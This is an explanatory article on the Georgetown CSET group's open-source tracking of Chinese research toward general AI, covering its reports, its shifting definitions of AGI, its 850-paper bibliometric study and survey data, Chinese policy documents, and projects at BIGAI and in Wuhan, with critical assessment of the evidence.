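# CSET's monitoring of China's paths to general artificial intelligence

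## What is CSET tracking, and what does it mean by "general AI"?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organization at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect security. It opened in January 2019. Since 2020 a small group there, led by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, has searched Chinese policy papers, scientific articles and institute websites to find out who in China is working toward general artificial intelligence. The term roughly means AI that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. The group uses open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It argues that China is pursuing several routes to general AI at once, and that the United States has no system able to track them.

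### The authors and their reports

Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, is a linguist and was formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis. CSET's *William Hannas* page lists a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics, two books on Asian writing systems, and later work on Chinese industrial espionage. Chang trained in mathematical statistics and taught Chinese document analysis at US government agencies for 12 years before joining CSET in 2019, according to CSET's *Huey-Meei Chang* page. Their most frequent co-author is the data scientist Daniel Chou. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, has contributed to several of the reports. Hannas and Chang specialize in documents and in what rival states do with technology. They study what Chinese scientists and officials write rather than building or testing AI systems.

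The series began in September 2020 with *China AI-Brain Research*, in which Hannas, Chang and colleagues described a nationwide Chinese effort to combine AI with neuroscience. Hannas and Chang condensed the argument for a defense journal in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021). In July 2022, Hannas, Chang and colleagues widened the subject from the brain to general AI by any route with *China's Advanced AI Research*, which described work at some 30 Chinese organizations and proposed a "watchboard" to track it. They then profiled the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, published in July 2023, they collected 850 scientific papers to check whether Chinese claims had research behind them. A March 2024 report listed by CSET covered brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and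 a computer, and particularly their nonmedical uses.

Three more reports came out in 2025. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) gathered Chinese scientists' doubts about the text-trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) described plans to use the city of Wuhan as a test bed for AI that learns from its surroundings. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025), written with Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, traced Chinese support for AI that learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, often through a robot. No further report seems to have followed in 2026. CSET's *Peer Watch* page showed nothing newer by the group in October, and the only later item on Hannas's own page in June was a podcast about the December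 report.

### Why the authors began with the brain

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its "New Generation AI Development Plan". The plan has three stages, the last of which ends in 2030 with China leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications. It also aims to "build for China a first-mover advantage in artificial intelligence development", in Hannas and Chang's translation. They take this to mean more than being early to market, reasoning that a country whose AI could help build better AI might extend its lead until nobody else could compete. They draw this reading from the literature on AI safety and present it as their own association; the quoted phrase is much vaguer. Analysts also dispute how far the plan commits China to general AI.

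Hannas and Chang were struck by how much of the plan concerns the brain. They counted 27 uses of the word "brain" and about 20 of the term for "brain-inspired", and found that two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory deal with brains or with joining people to machines. This interest predated the plan. Chinese planners had put brain science and cognition among their top research priorities in 2006, whereas AI did not appear in a ministry notice until 2015. In March 2016 the government approved a 15-year China Brain Project. Hannas and Chang thought that Western discussion of Chinese AI had missed all this, which made neuroscience an obvious place to start.

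According to Hannas and colleagues (2020), the program aimed to "merge" human and artificial intelligence. They distinguished two senses of the word. Figuratively, merging means making AI easier for people to work with, for instance when making decisions. Literally, it means erasing the differences between how brains and machines work. Three fields of research contribute to merging: brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. Within brain-inspired AI, they cared most about what they call the "strong" kind, in which researchers describe real brain processes mathematically and run those descriptions on a computer. The "weak" kind uses the brain only as a metaphor and includes any software whose results resemble something a brain can do.

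"Merge" is a strong translation, though. The Chinese word is 混合, which the same authors elsewhere translate as "blend", and the passages of the 2017 plan that Hannas and Chang quote use "mixed" and "hybrid" in English. Under "hybrid enhanced intelligence", the plan lists research on systems with a human in the loop, collaboration between brains and computers, and groups of people and machines working together. Much of this fits the figurative sense better than the literal one. According to the 2020 report, some of the Chinese scientists involved believed the work might someday lead to artificial general intelligence, but the report found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent.

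### The argument against "AGI"

Hannas and colleagues needed a name for general AI reached by any route. They argued in 2022 that the usual English term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), had "lost its operative value". Their complaint starts from the fact that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Definitions of AGI avoid this problem by using humans as the standard, so that an AGI is a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. The proposed tests do the same. In the Turing Test a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and in the Robot College Student Test it must do what a student does.

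The paper accepts human thought as one example of general problem solving but objects to the associations with emotion, consciousness and morality that come with it. Developers who have these in mind may aim for more than they need. Analysts may overlook a capable system because it does not resemble a mind, or may ignore the research of countries "like China less wedded to anthropomorphic paradigms".

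CSET's definition of general AI follows the word order of the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" sits next to "intelligence" and suggests the "general intelligence" of psychologists, a single factor inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In Chinese, "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the term means AI with a wide range and no necessary link to people. In CSET's view, China had solved the problem of this association "possibly without thinking about it". CSET defines general AI as software that can function in novel circumstances with greater autonomy and effectiveness, and that may or may not resemble human intelligence.

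This argument is ingenious, but word order is weak evidence of what people mean, and the history of the term suggests the opposite. Hannas and Chang recounted that history in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Mercy Kuo's late-2025 interview with them for The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, who popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang, who proposed the Chinese term, were naming the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, and kept "AGI" only because he feared that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI". After reading thousands of Chinese documents, Hannas and Chang had found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese, and they advised against getting "hung up on psycholinguistic nuances". They thereby gave up the linguistic evidence that China has a less human-centered goal. The practical warning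 still holds, since someone who looks only for humanlike machines can miss those that are not humanlike.

Translation is still a problem because 通用 can also mean "general-purpose". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes an English version of China's 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026), which calls for exploring pathways toward "Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, 通用 describes large models and is translated as "general-purpose". An English reader therefore sees a grand ambition followed by a product category, although the Chinese uses the same word for both.

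### Five paths, three areas

For a working idea of intelligence the 2022 report borrows definitions that leave people out, among them an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The authors then set out five ways in which somebody might, in principle, build such a thing:

1. **Algorithms that emulate intelligent behavior.** Researchers take their cues from what people can do and write programs that do it, whatever goes on inside the brain. This is the majority approach and includes today's machine learning.
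2. **Reverse-engineering the brain.** Here the structure comes first. If engineers copy a human brain closely enough, the reasoning goes, intelligence will emerge from the copy. The extreme case is whole-brain emulation, a working simulation of an entire brain.
3. **Simulated evolution.** Natural selection produced intelligence over a very long time. Algorithms that ran fast enough might repeat the same cumulative work of selection and force intelligence to emerge, without anyone having understood it beforehand.
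4. **Non-human forms of intelligence.** This is more a widening of the definition than a technique. Any new kind of AI that can achieve a wide range of goals would count, however alien its workings.
5. **Brain-computer interfaces.** Human and machine reach the goal together. The authors mention tiny chips embedded in the brain and the "offloading" of some thinking to a computer, and call both hypothetical.

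They offer these as prototypes that merge in practice. Theorists do not even agree on whether an emulated brain would be AI at all.

CSET tracks only three areas. "Mainstream" computation corresponds to the first of the five paths, brain-inspired AI (with connectomics and whole-brain emulation) to the second, and brain-computer interfaces to the fifth. Simulated evolution and non-human intelligence have no area of their own, so any Chinese work on them would have to appear under another heading, most likely mainstream computation. The report justifies this division by saying that it matches China's own, which most Chinese AI scientists support and state documents have used since 2016. This makes searching easier, because institutes and funding programs already use the same labels. But the division is odd for a report that had just urged analysts to look beyond the human model, since two of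 the three areas are about the human brain and the path furthest from it is left out. The report admits that it may have missed a transformative development "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

Embodied AI is missing from both lists. In 2022 it came up mainly as a complication, a requirement of certain approaches to AGI. By December 2025 it was the subject of a report subtitled "A Path to AGI".

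### A definition that moved

The meaning of the goal changed as well, as the authors' own wording shows.

| Report | What "general AI" or "AGI" means | Is human ability the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Hannas and colleagues, September 2020 | "Human-equivalent" AI | Yes |
| Hannas and colleagues, July 2022 | Software that functions autonomously in novel circumstances | No |
| CSET, July 2023 | "Broadly capable" AI, "also called" AGI | Left open |
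| Hannas and colleagues, January 2025 | AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills across many tasks | Yes |
| Hannas and colleagues, May 2025 | Intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills at most cognitive operations | Yes |
| Hannas and colleagues, December 2025 | AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human | Yes |

CSET's 2022 definition was an exception in not measuring general AI against people. In January 2025 CSET still avoided the term "AGI", on the old ground that emotion and consciousness may not be necessary, but it was again using humans as the benchmark. By December it was listing easier acquisition of emotional, motivational and social intelligence among the theoretical advantages of embodied AI that learns among humans. Those were many of the associations it had wanted to drop in 2022. CSET's later usage is the common one. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*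 (2026) gives the general definition of AGI as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks.

A Chinese language model shows why this matters. In 2021 the search company Baidu and Pengcheng Lab launched ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has 260 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It achieved state-of-the-art scores on 60 language tasks and could take on new ones with few labeled examples. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues included it in their survey of Chinese work toward general AI and cited OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of the same trend from narrow to broad AI. If general AI means software with a broad range of abilities, a program that handles 60 tasks is direct evidence of movement toward it, even without a comparison to human abilities.

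Under the January 2025 definition, the same 60 scores are of little use, because an analyst now has to ask whether the model can reason, plan, keep learning and carry a skill from one field to another about as well as people do. Hannas and colleagues asked this of language models much stronger than Baidu's and judged their capabilities "a far cry from GAI", their abbreviation for general AI. A system like ERNIE, which counted as a step toward general AI under the earlier definition, may be a dead end under this one.

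The 2022 definition is loose enough that almost any laboratory with a versatile language model counts as working toward general AI, which makes it easy to compile a long list. The later definition is stricter about results, but it depends more on the analyst's opinion of which methods could ever reach human level, and specialists disagree about that. A count of Chinese institutions made under the 2022 definition therefore can't be used as a count of institutions on their way to AGI in the later sense unless each one is reassessed.

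## What evidence is there that China is pursuing general AI by several routes?

The 2022 count of institutions comes from a "seed list" that Hannas and colleagues drew up for later research, with ten entries for each of their three areas. They chose organizations for their standing, accomplishments, publications and declared intent, using Chinese websites they judged reliable. The 30 entries cover 29 organizations, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) appears under both mainstream computation and brain-computer interfaces.

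One example from each area shows the range. In mainstream computation, the DAMO Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company Alibaba, announced a trillion-parameter language model in June 2021 and said it aimed to build the world's leading AGI model. Within five months it had released a model ten times larger. In brain-inspired research, the HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics maps mammalian brains at high resolution and hopes to draw lessons for AI from their wiring. In brain-computer interfaces, NeuraMatrix, a company that came out of Tsinghua University in 2019, develops brain implants and openly aims to increase the mental powers of healthy people.

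CSET describes all three as "pursuing general AI", but only Alibaba had explicitly set itself that goal. CSET's sorting of institutions by approach is also loose. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the brain-inspired list, although it built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. Bohai University is listed as a user of compute-intensive "big data" methods because of one professor in its education college, who collaborates with the AGI theorist Pei Wang. The list is good evidence that Chinese institutions do several kinds of advanced research, but weaker evidence that each kind is an attempt at general AI.

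Funding data have the same limitation. From incomplete records, Hannas and colleagues counted 69 grants, averaging about $118,000, that China's National Natural Science Foundation gave in 2018 for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. They left out a $10.2 million grant to Luo Qingming, the founder of Brainsmatics, for a whole-brain mapping system. That grant was worth more than the other 69 combined. It clearly shows official interest in mapping the brain, but brain maps are useful for neuroscience and medicine as well as AI.

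Some of the brain-inspired work may have been existing research under a new label. The computational neuroscientist Jennifer Wang, who assessed Chinese research for Hannas and colleagues in 2020, thought the more provincial institutes had gladly taken the extra money in 2016 and carried on with what they were already doing. She also found a core of scientists with a real interest in the subject, most of them at new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai.

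### What 49 researchers believed

For the same 2020 report, CSET asked Chinese researchers whether brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, defined in the question as "human-equivalent intelligence or better". CSET reported that 74 percent thought it would. It had invited 842 people and received 49 complete answers, a response rate of 5.8 percent. The survey ran from January to March 2020, through the Chinese New Year holiday and the first outbreak of COVID-19.

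The 74 percent who said yes were 36 of the 49 respondents. Of the 24 who specialized in brain-inspired AI, 83 percent said yes, compared with 64 percent of the 25 who worked elsewhere in AI or neuroscience. Even a random sample of 49 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, since people who believe in a field are probably more willing to answer 42 questions about it. Among those who expected AGI, 63 percent thought it was more than ten years away.

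In a larger international survey, published in 2018 and cited by Hannas and colleagues, the median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 28 years and the median American in 76. Both surveys suggest that Chinese researchers took the idea seriously, but they did not measure how many were working on it.

### How CSET collected 850 papers

To find out whether Chinese scientists were doing the research they talked about, CSET turned to their publications in 2023. The procedure had eight steps:

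1. Draw up Chinese and English search terms that map the field.
2. Run them on the internet and in journal databases.
3. Have experts select the relevant papers.
4. Search again with details from those papers, such as authors, laboratories and funding codes.
5. Merge the results and reconcile different versions of the same name.
6. Have experts assess the content and quality.
7. Identify the main people and institutions.
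8. Judge where the field is going.

Step 5 is difficult because many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, and English-language journals often shorten given names to initials. Despite Hannas's expertise in Asian writing systems, the team could not work out the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of the first authors in these journals.

The search terms covered twelve topics. Three concern abilities that people usually associate with minds: awareness (including self-consciousness and moral reasoning), memory of past episodes, and "sensemaking", which includes common sense and causal reasoning. Another five are affective computing, which deals with emotion; embodiment, which deals with robots and navigation; brain-inspired AI; brain-like hardware; and applications with a human in the loop. The remaining four are routine subjects of machine learning research worldwide: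 perception, generative models, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, here grouped with planning and imagination), and "pattern recognition learning", which includes learning from few examples.

CSET began with about 500 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, the years after the 2017 plan. It included machine-learning papers that aimed at some human ability even if they didn't draw on neuroscience, and defended this choice by citing Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's color doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. It excluded pure neuroscience papers and thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and drones.

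The next task was to decide whose other work to look for. The team scored each paper and searched for more by its authors if it earned at least three points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The study's expert judged the paper significant | 2 |
| The journal ranked in the top half | 1 |
| A national-level body funded the work | 1 |
| Citations, adjusted for age, were in the top half | 1 |
| Downloads, adjusted for age, were in the top half | 1 |

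A paper that the expert approved therefore needed only one more point, which above-average downloads could provide. Any other paper had to meet three of the remaining four criteria. If each of those four had an even chance of being met, an approved paper would pass 15 times in 16 and any other paper 5 times in 16. In practice the criteria overlap, since good journals attract citations, but the expert's opinion still matters most. CSET called the exercise a time-saving measure. It determined which authors received a second look, though not which papers stayed in the collection, so one person's taste influenced what the team found next.

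These author searches produced about 130 papers, which brought the total to 506 after pruning. The team then looked for papers by leading scientists from its earlier reports, papers featured on institutes' websites, and papers from two big AI conferences and a few English-language journals. It ended with 850 papers.

### What the papers contain

CSET found papers on all twelve topics. It placed 105 papers under more than one topic, and another 61 discussed AGI in general without addressing a specific problem. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

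The team recorded three or, in rare cases, four authors per paper, which gave about 1,760 Chinese names. CSET took this as a sign of a broad talent base, though only 245 of these people appeared on two or more papers and the other 86 percent appeared on just one. Many of this last group may be scientists with a lasting interest in general AI, or they may have written a single paper, such as one on learning from few examples, that happened to match a search term. The most committed group was much smaller, with ten authors who had seven or more papers each. Five of them worked at CASIA, including its director, Xu Bo.

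CSET's collection included papers from 370 Chinese institutions. Peking University led with 153 papers, followed by CASIA with 152, Tsinghua University with 139 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 104. BIGAI, founded only in 2020, had 39. CSET added up the counts for these five Beijing institutions and reported a total of 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection.

That percentage is too high, because the sum counts joint papers more than once. CSET gives an average of 3.9 papers for each of 370 Chinese institutions, or about 1,440 credits for 850 papers, so the average paper was credited to more than one institution. The five in Beijing are also closely connected. Xu Bo, for example, runs CASIA and is a dean at the academy's university. If all the university's papers were also CASIA's, and all of BIGAI's were shared with Peking or Tsinghua, the total would be at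 most 444 papers, or 52 percent. The true share depends on overlaps that CSET did not publish. Two of the English-language journals it searched were also CASIA's own, which, if anything, raised CASIA's count. Beijing's lead is still clear, since each of its top three institutions had more than twice as many papers as Zhejiang University, the highest-ranked institution outside the capital.

Foreign institutions played a modest part. American affiliations appeared on 66 papers, British ones on 18, and Australian and Singaporean ones on 11 each. The counts for all ten foreign locations add up to 122, or at most 14 percent of the collection. The University of California, Los Angeles, where BIGAI's director Zhu Songchun had run a research center for 18 years, accounted for 28 affiliation claims. CSET inferred that foreign contributions support the research but don't drive it. That seems right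 for co-authorship, but affiliations don't show where researchers trained, and 86 percent of those in the 2020 survey had studied or worked abroad.

### Do the papers prove the claim?

A country with no interest in general AI might have produced much the same collection of papers, because any large community of AI researchers publishes on perception, memory, reasoning and reinforcement learning. CSET searched for papers on topics it regarded as steps toward general AI, kept the ones its experts judged relevant, and found that Chinese scientists were working on all of those topics. It did not run the same search for the United States, Britain or Japan, so it could not show that China does more of this work than other countries or does it for a different purpose. Part of the large total under pattern recognition learning also comes from work on face, gait and emotion recognition, which owes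 much to China's demand for surveillance.

Some of CSET's cross-checks are partly circular. CSET was encouraged that its ten most prolific authors had already surfaced in its earlier research, but it had searched by name for leading scientists from that research. It was also encouraged that 17 of the 20 organizations on its first two 2022 lists appeared in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers, but its sources had included institute websites. Two of the three missing organizations were brain research centers, which dropped out because AI played only a supporting role in their papers. This is a reason to doubt whether they belonged on a list of institutions pursuing general AI.

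CSET acknowledged several of these problems. People outside the team can inspect the spreadsheet and the papers but cannot reproduce the experts' choices. Important research may be secret. The team could not get the full texts of Chinese theses, which may be more relevant than the journal articles, judging by their titles. CSET also conceded that modeling human thought, the path assumed in the study, might not be the quickest or most likely.

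CSET responded to the charge that it had chosen papers selectively by saying it had never meant to describe Chinese AI research as a whole. It wanted to know whether scientists who said they were working toward general AI had any research to show for it. A selective collection is reasonable for that limited purpose, and it shows that people such as Xu Bo and Zhu Songchun's colleagues at BIGAI do have such research. The 61 papers on AGI itself, about 7 percent of the number collected, are better evidence of intent than hundreds of papers on vision or learning.

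CSET set aside most papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study. For *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), two experts independently judged whether papers showed a current or potential use for enhancing the mind beyond restoring lost functions. They agreed that 106 of the first 1,562 candidates did. Searches for co-authors and cited works raised the total to 663 papers, and the team added 114 patents. Most of the research used electrodes on the scalp, often to detect emotion, attention or fatigue. The experts thought it as sophisticated as American and British work, though Maximilian Riesenhuber considered controlling drones with brain signals a gimmick for now, since hand controls work much better. The link to general AI is weak. CSET had noted a year earlier that only a few of 4,078 Chinese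 papers on brain-computer interfaces had a specific AGI focus.

### Is general AI a goal of the Chinese state?

CSET thought that China's government shared its scientists' aim of developing general AI. It wrote that the 2017 plan identified general AI as a key to leading the world in AI and gaining a first-mover advantage. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, published a different reading by Heide, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. According to Heide, the plan and later policies rarely mentioned general systems, and the leadership's interest became visible only in 2023.

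The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) occurs once in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), in a box of research topics. It appears in the last of five topics under "big data intelligence theory", in a phrase that means roughly "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". The standard English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has "common AI data models" instead. The plan's goals for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but not general AI. The "first-mover advantage" it seeks is in AI development as a whole, and CSET makes the link to general AI itself.

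The State Council's plan does call for AI with strong powers of generalization, brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning, and hybrid systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. These goals can reasonably be read as general AI under other names, if general AI means broadly capable software, as CSET defined it in 2022. General AI would still be one ambition among many in the plan, which also covers smart farms and courts.

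The evidence is much better from 2023 onward. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that "importance should be attached" (Heide's translation) to developing general AI. Within weeks, Beijing's city government followed with measures to provide computing power and data for large models. It also promised to support research on other ways of building general AI.

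Johnson (2025), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, goes further than Heide in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, arguing that AGI has been part of the Party's plans since 2017. His evidence for the early years is the phrase from the box of research topics, but he later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. For 2025 he cites an industry ministry meeting about "general large models and industry-specific large models". Alongside "industry-specific", "general" most naturally means general-purpose, so the phrase is poor evidence of a plan for AGI.

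Johnson's local examples and the 2026 five-year plan support CSET's view of a diversified effort better than the 2017 plan does. Beijing's 2023 measures mention embodied and brain-inspired systems as new paths toward AGI. Shanghai's April 2025 call for AGI research singled out embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The five-year plan calls for exploring pathways to AGI.

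Johnson was arguing against a common view that China cares mainly about applying AI. The best recent evidence for that view is the "AI+" policy of August 2025, in which the State Council (2025) urged faster adoption in virtually every industry. The Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), sets targets for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The opening section's goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 do not mention general AI. The 2017 plan had already directed officials to "remain oriented toward application", in DigiChina's translation, and set targets for the size of the AI industry. In CSET's 2020 survey, 92 percent of the researchers called inadequate basic research an obstacle to China's AI program.

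Johnson replies that wide use and frontier research reinforce each other, and the "AI+" policy does encourage research on various AI paths. The Chinese government could want both, but it has set numerical targets and deadlines for adoption, while for general AI it has mostly asked for exploration and attention.

The publication dates also limit what CSET's 850 papers can show about the state. Nearly all of them appeared before the Politburo's statement of April 2023, so those can't be a response to it. They record what Chinese scientists chose to study, often with public money, when state policy gave general AI only a brief mention.

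## Why do some Chinese institutes look beyond language models, and what are they building?

Several leading scientists in CSET's collection doubted that language models alone could lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, rejected that route altogether. Others wanted to connect language models to robots, simulated worlds or programs that copy parts of the brain. Hannas and colleagues thought this range of approaches might give China an advantage, since American companies had put most of their money into language models.

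### BIGAI and "small data, big task"

Johnson notes that BIGAI opened in late 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and the national science ministry. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, which condenses a May 2023 profile, no other Chinese AI laboratory so openly made AGI its only mission. The institute had room for 1,000 staff and had recruited about 30 top scientists educated at American and British universities. Zhu, its director, told state bodies that he considered the project as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programs that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

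CSET describes BIGAI as operationally "amalgamated" with the AI centers of Peking and Tsinghua universities. Zhu is one of the links between them. He returned from the United States in 2020 to head Peking University's AI institute, became the first dean of the university's new school of intelligence in 2021, and leads an AGI class that the two universities run jointly, according to IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026).

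CSET has had trouble classifying BIGAI. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues listed it under mainstream computation, alongside Alibaba's language models. A year later CSET wrote that BIGAI had chosen not to build such models and was doing research on "brain cognition and neuroscience" instead. Neither label fits well, since Zhu's field is computer vision and much of BIGAI's published work is on agents that act in simulated environments.

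Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task". Developers give a language model trillions of words and one small task, predicting the next word. Zhu's agent would start with far less data but face an open-ended range of tasks, and would learn common sense about objects and people by acting among them. Hannas and colleagues reported in January 2025 that Zhu sets three conditions for general AI. The system must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance, generate tasks for itself, and be driven by values rather than data.

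"Values" here covers both motivation and morality, including social norms. An agent without instructions needs a reason to prefer one goal to another, much as a child needs curiosity or hunger. Zhu's proposed test of general AI covers both kinds of values, with levels that run from "elementary self-value" to "group value". It also covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. He argues that an agent with the right values inside it would be safer than a language model whose developers correct bad answers one by one. This assumes that engineers can specify the values correctly and that the agent will keep them as it learns, which is an unsolved problem.

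BIGAI's main attempt at such an agent is Tong Tong. The team judges that some of its cognitive and behavioral abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old, according to *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), an article for Tencent's technology news service. In March 2026, BIGAI presented version 3.0, which has upgraded spatial, cognitive and social abilities, and a "Tong brain" meant to connect the agent to physical robots. Tong Tong had not yet proved commercially viable.

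### A test with blocks and jigsaws

In December 2025 BIGAI described the kind of world in which it wants agents to learn. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents 115 simulated indoor scenes and a virtual town, all built with a video-game engine. In one test, the researchers gave 17 language models that can also process images eight household tasks inspired by research on early childhood. At each step, a model received pictures of the room and a text file listing the names, colors and positions of objects. It then wrote out its reasoning and a series of commands, such as one to pick something up, and the simulator carried out the commands. This continued until the model finished or ran out of time.

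| Task | Best score out of 100 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Working out what buttons do | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 24.53. In another test the models had to interview simulated characters and find seats that suited them all. They did worst on preferences that depended on the layout of the room. Sun and colleagues concluded that current models were weakest at spatial reasoning and planning physical actions.

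The results fit Zhu's argument, but they don't show that his alternative works better. Sun and colleagues gave no score for Tong Tong. They also gave no human scores for the household tasks, so the results can't be compared with a five-year-old's. They used the models without extra training, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with unfamiliar commands. They did train an agent by trial and error on a simpler task, finding paper balls scattered through several rooms. It succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for people, and often hit obstacles or got stuck. BIGAI itself uses language models to help control the other characters in its simulated world.

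### Who wants to replace language models, and who wants to add to them?

Zhu's objections are the most sweeping of those Hannas and colleagues collected in January 2025. He said that language models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He compared China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA, believes that only a system that mirrors the brain's structure and mechanisms can produce meaningful AI. He is building one from artificial neurons that communicate in timed pulses. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, agreed with the American critic Gary Marcus that the current route would not lead to real intelligence.

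Tang Jie is a Tsinghua professor who has designed several language models and founded the company Zhipu. He thought that making models larger "still has a long way to go" but would not guarantee general AI, and that human-level systems would have to be embodied in the world. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expected scaling to keep working, and he wanted to combine large models with brain-inspired and embodied AI.

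Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, complained that language models waste computing power and do not truly understand the physical world. He proposed combining them with explicit models of that world and structured databases of facts. Xu Bo of CASIA and the neuroscientist Pu Muming thought that interacting with an environment would help language models progress toward general AI.

Hannas and colleagues called the Western focus on language models a "monoculture". The quotations only partly support their contrast with China. Tang, Huang, Zhang, Xu and Pu all wanted to improve or extend language models, as many Western developers do, and Hannas and colleagues also noted that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of foreign experts. Several critics also run institutes that depend on support for other approaches. Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI similarly included four items on large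 models and one on new paths.

To see whether research supported the statements, the team searched for papers from 2021 or later that mentioned both general AI and language models and had mainly Chinese authors. It found about 35 in CSET's database of scientific literature and another 43 through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

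Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers. At least five others, judging by their titles, are about improving pretrained models, for example by tuning them more efficiently or adapting them to specialized fields. Another is about the opportunities ChatGPT creates for economics. The list shows that Chinese researchers study the weaknesses of language models, but researchers who want to improve these models also do that. The evidence that some are looking for alternatives comes mainly from a few groups, especially those of Zhu, Zeng and Xu.

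### What has Wuhan built?

In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues described an attempt to apply some of these ideas in Wuhan, an inland city with large computing centers. The attempt has two parts, run by different organizations in the same high-tech zone.

In May 2021, CASIA, Huawei and the zone's administrators announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to supply AI to Wuhan's factories, laboratories and businesses, and eventually to produce AGI under Chinese control. The Wuhan AI Computing Center opened that month. By September 2024 it had quadrupled its initial capacity, and it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. These figures suggest a working industrial service. But the center's flagship is a large model, Zidong Taichu, which handles text, images and other data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters. CASIA hopes that such models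 will keep evolving in "open and complex environments". Hannas and colleagues contrasted this aim with Western models trained on static information, but they gave no measurements of how much Zidong Taichu had learned from its use in Wuhan.

Peking University opened an AI institute in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society whose simulated people interact with one another and with public services. Planners could test a policy in the simulator before applying it to the real city. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and by October Zhu was presenting version 1.0. In March 2025, Chen Shuo of BIGAI said the system built a virtual society of millions of people and could "accurately deduce" how society operates.

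It is much less clear what the builders have demonstrated. Hannas and colleagues quoted the builders' claims at length but reported no test in which the simulator predicted something about Wuhan that later happened. They cited a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing. In the quoted passage, the foundation asks researchers for realistic simulations and for a system to assess whether simulation data are credible. The passage doesn't mention Wuhan, and it suggests that reliable ways of checking such simulators still had to be developed.

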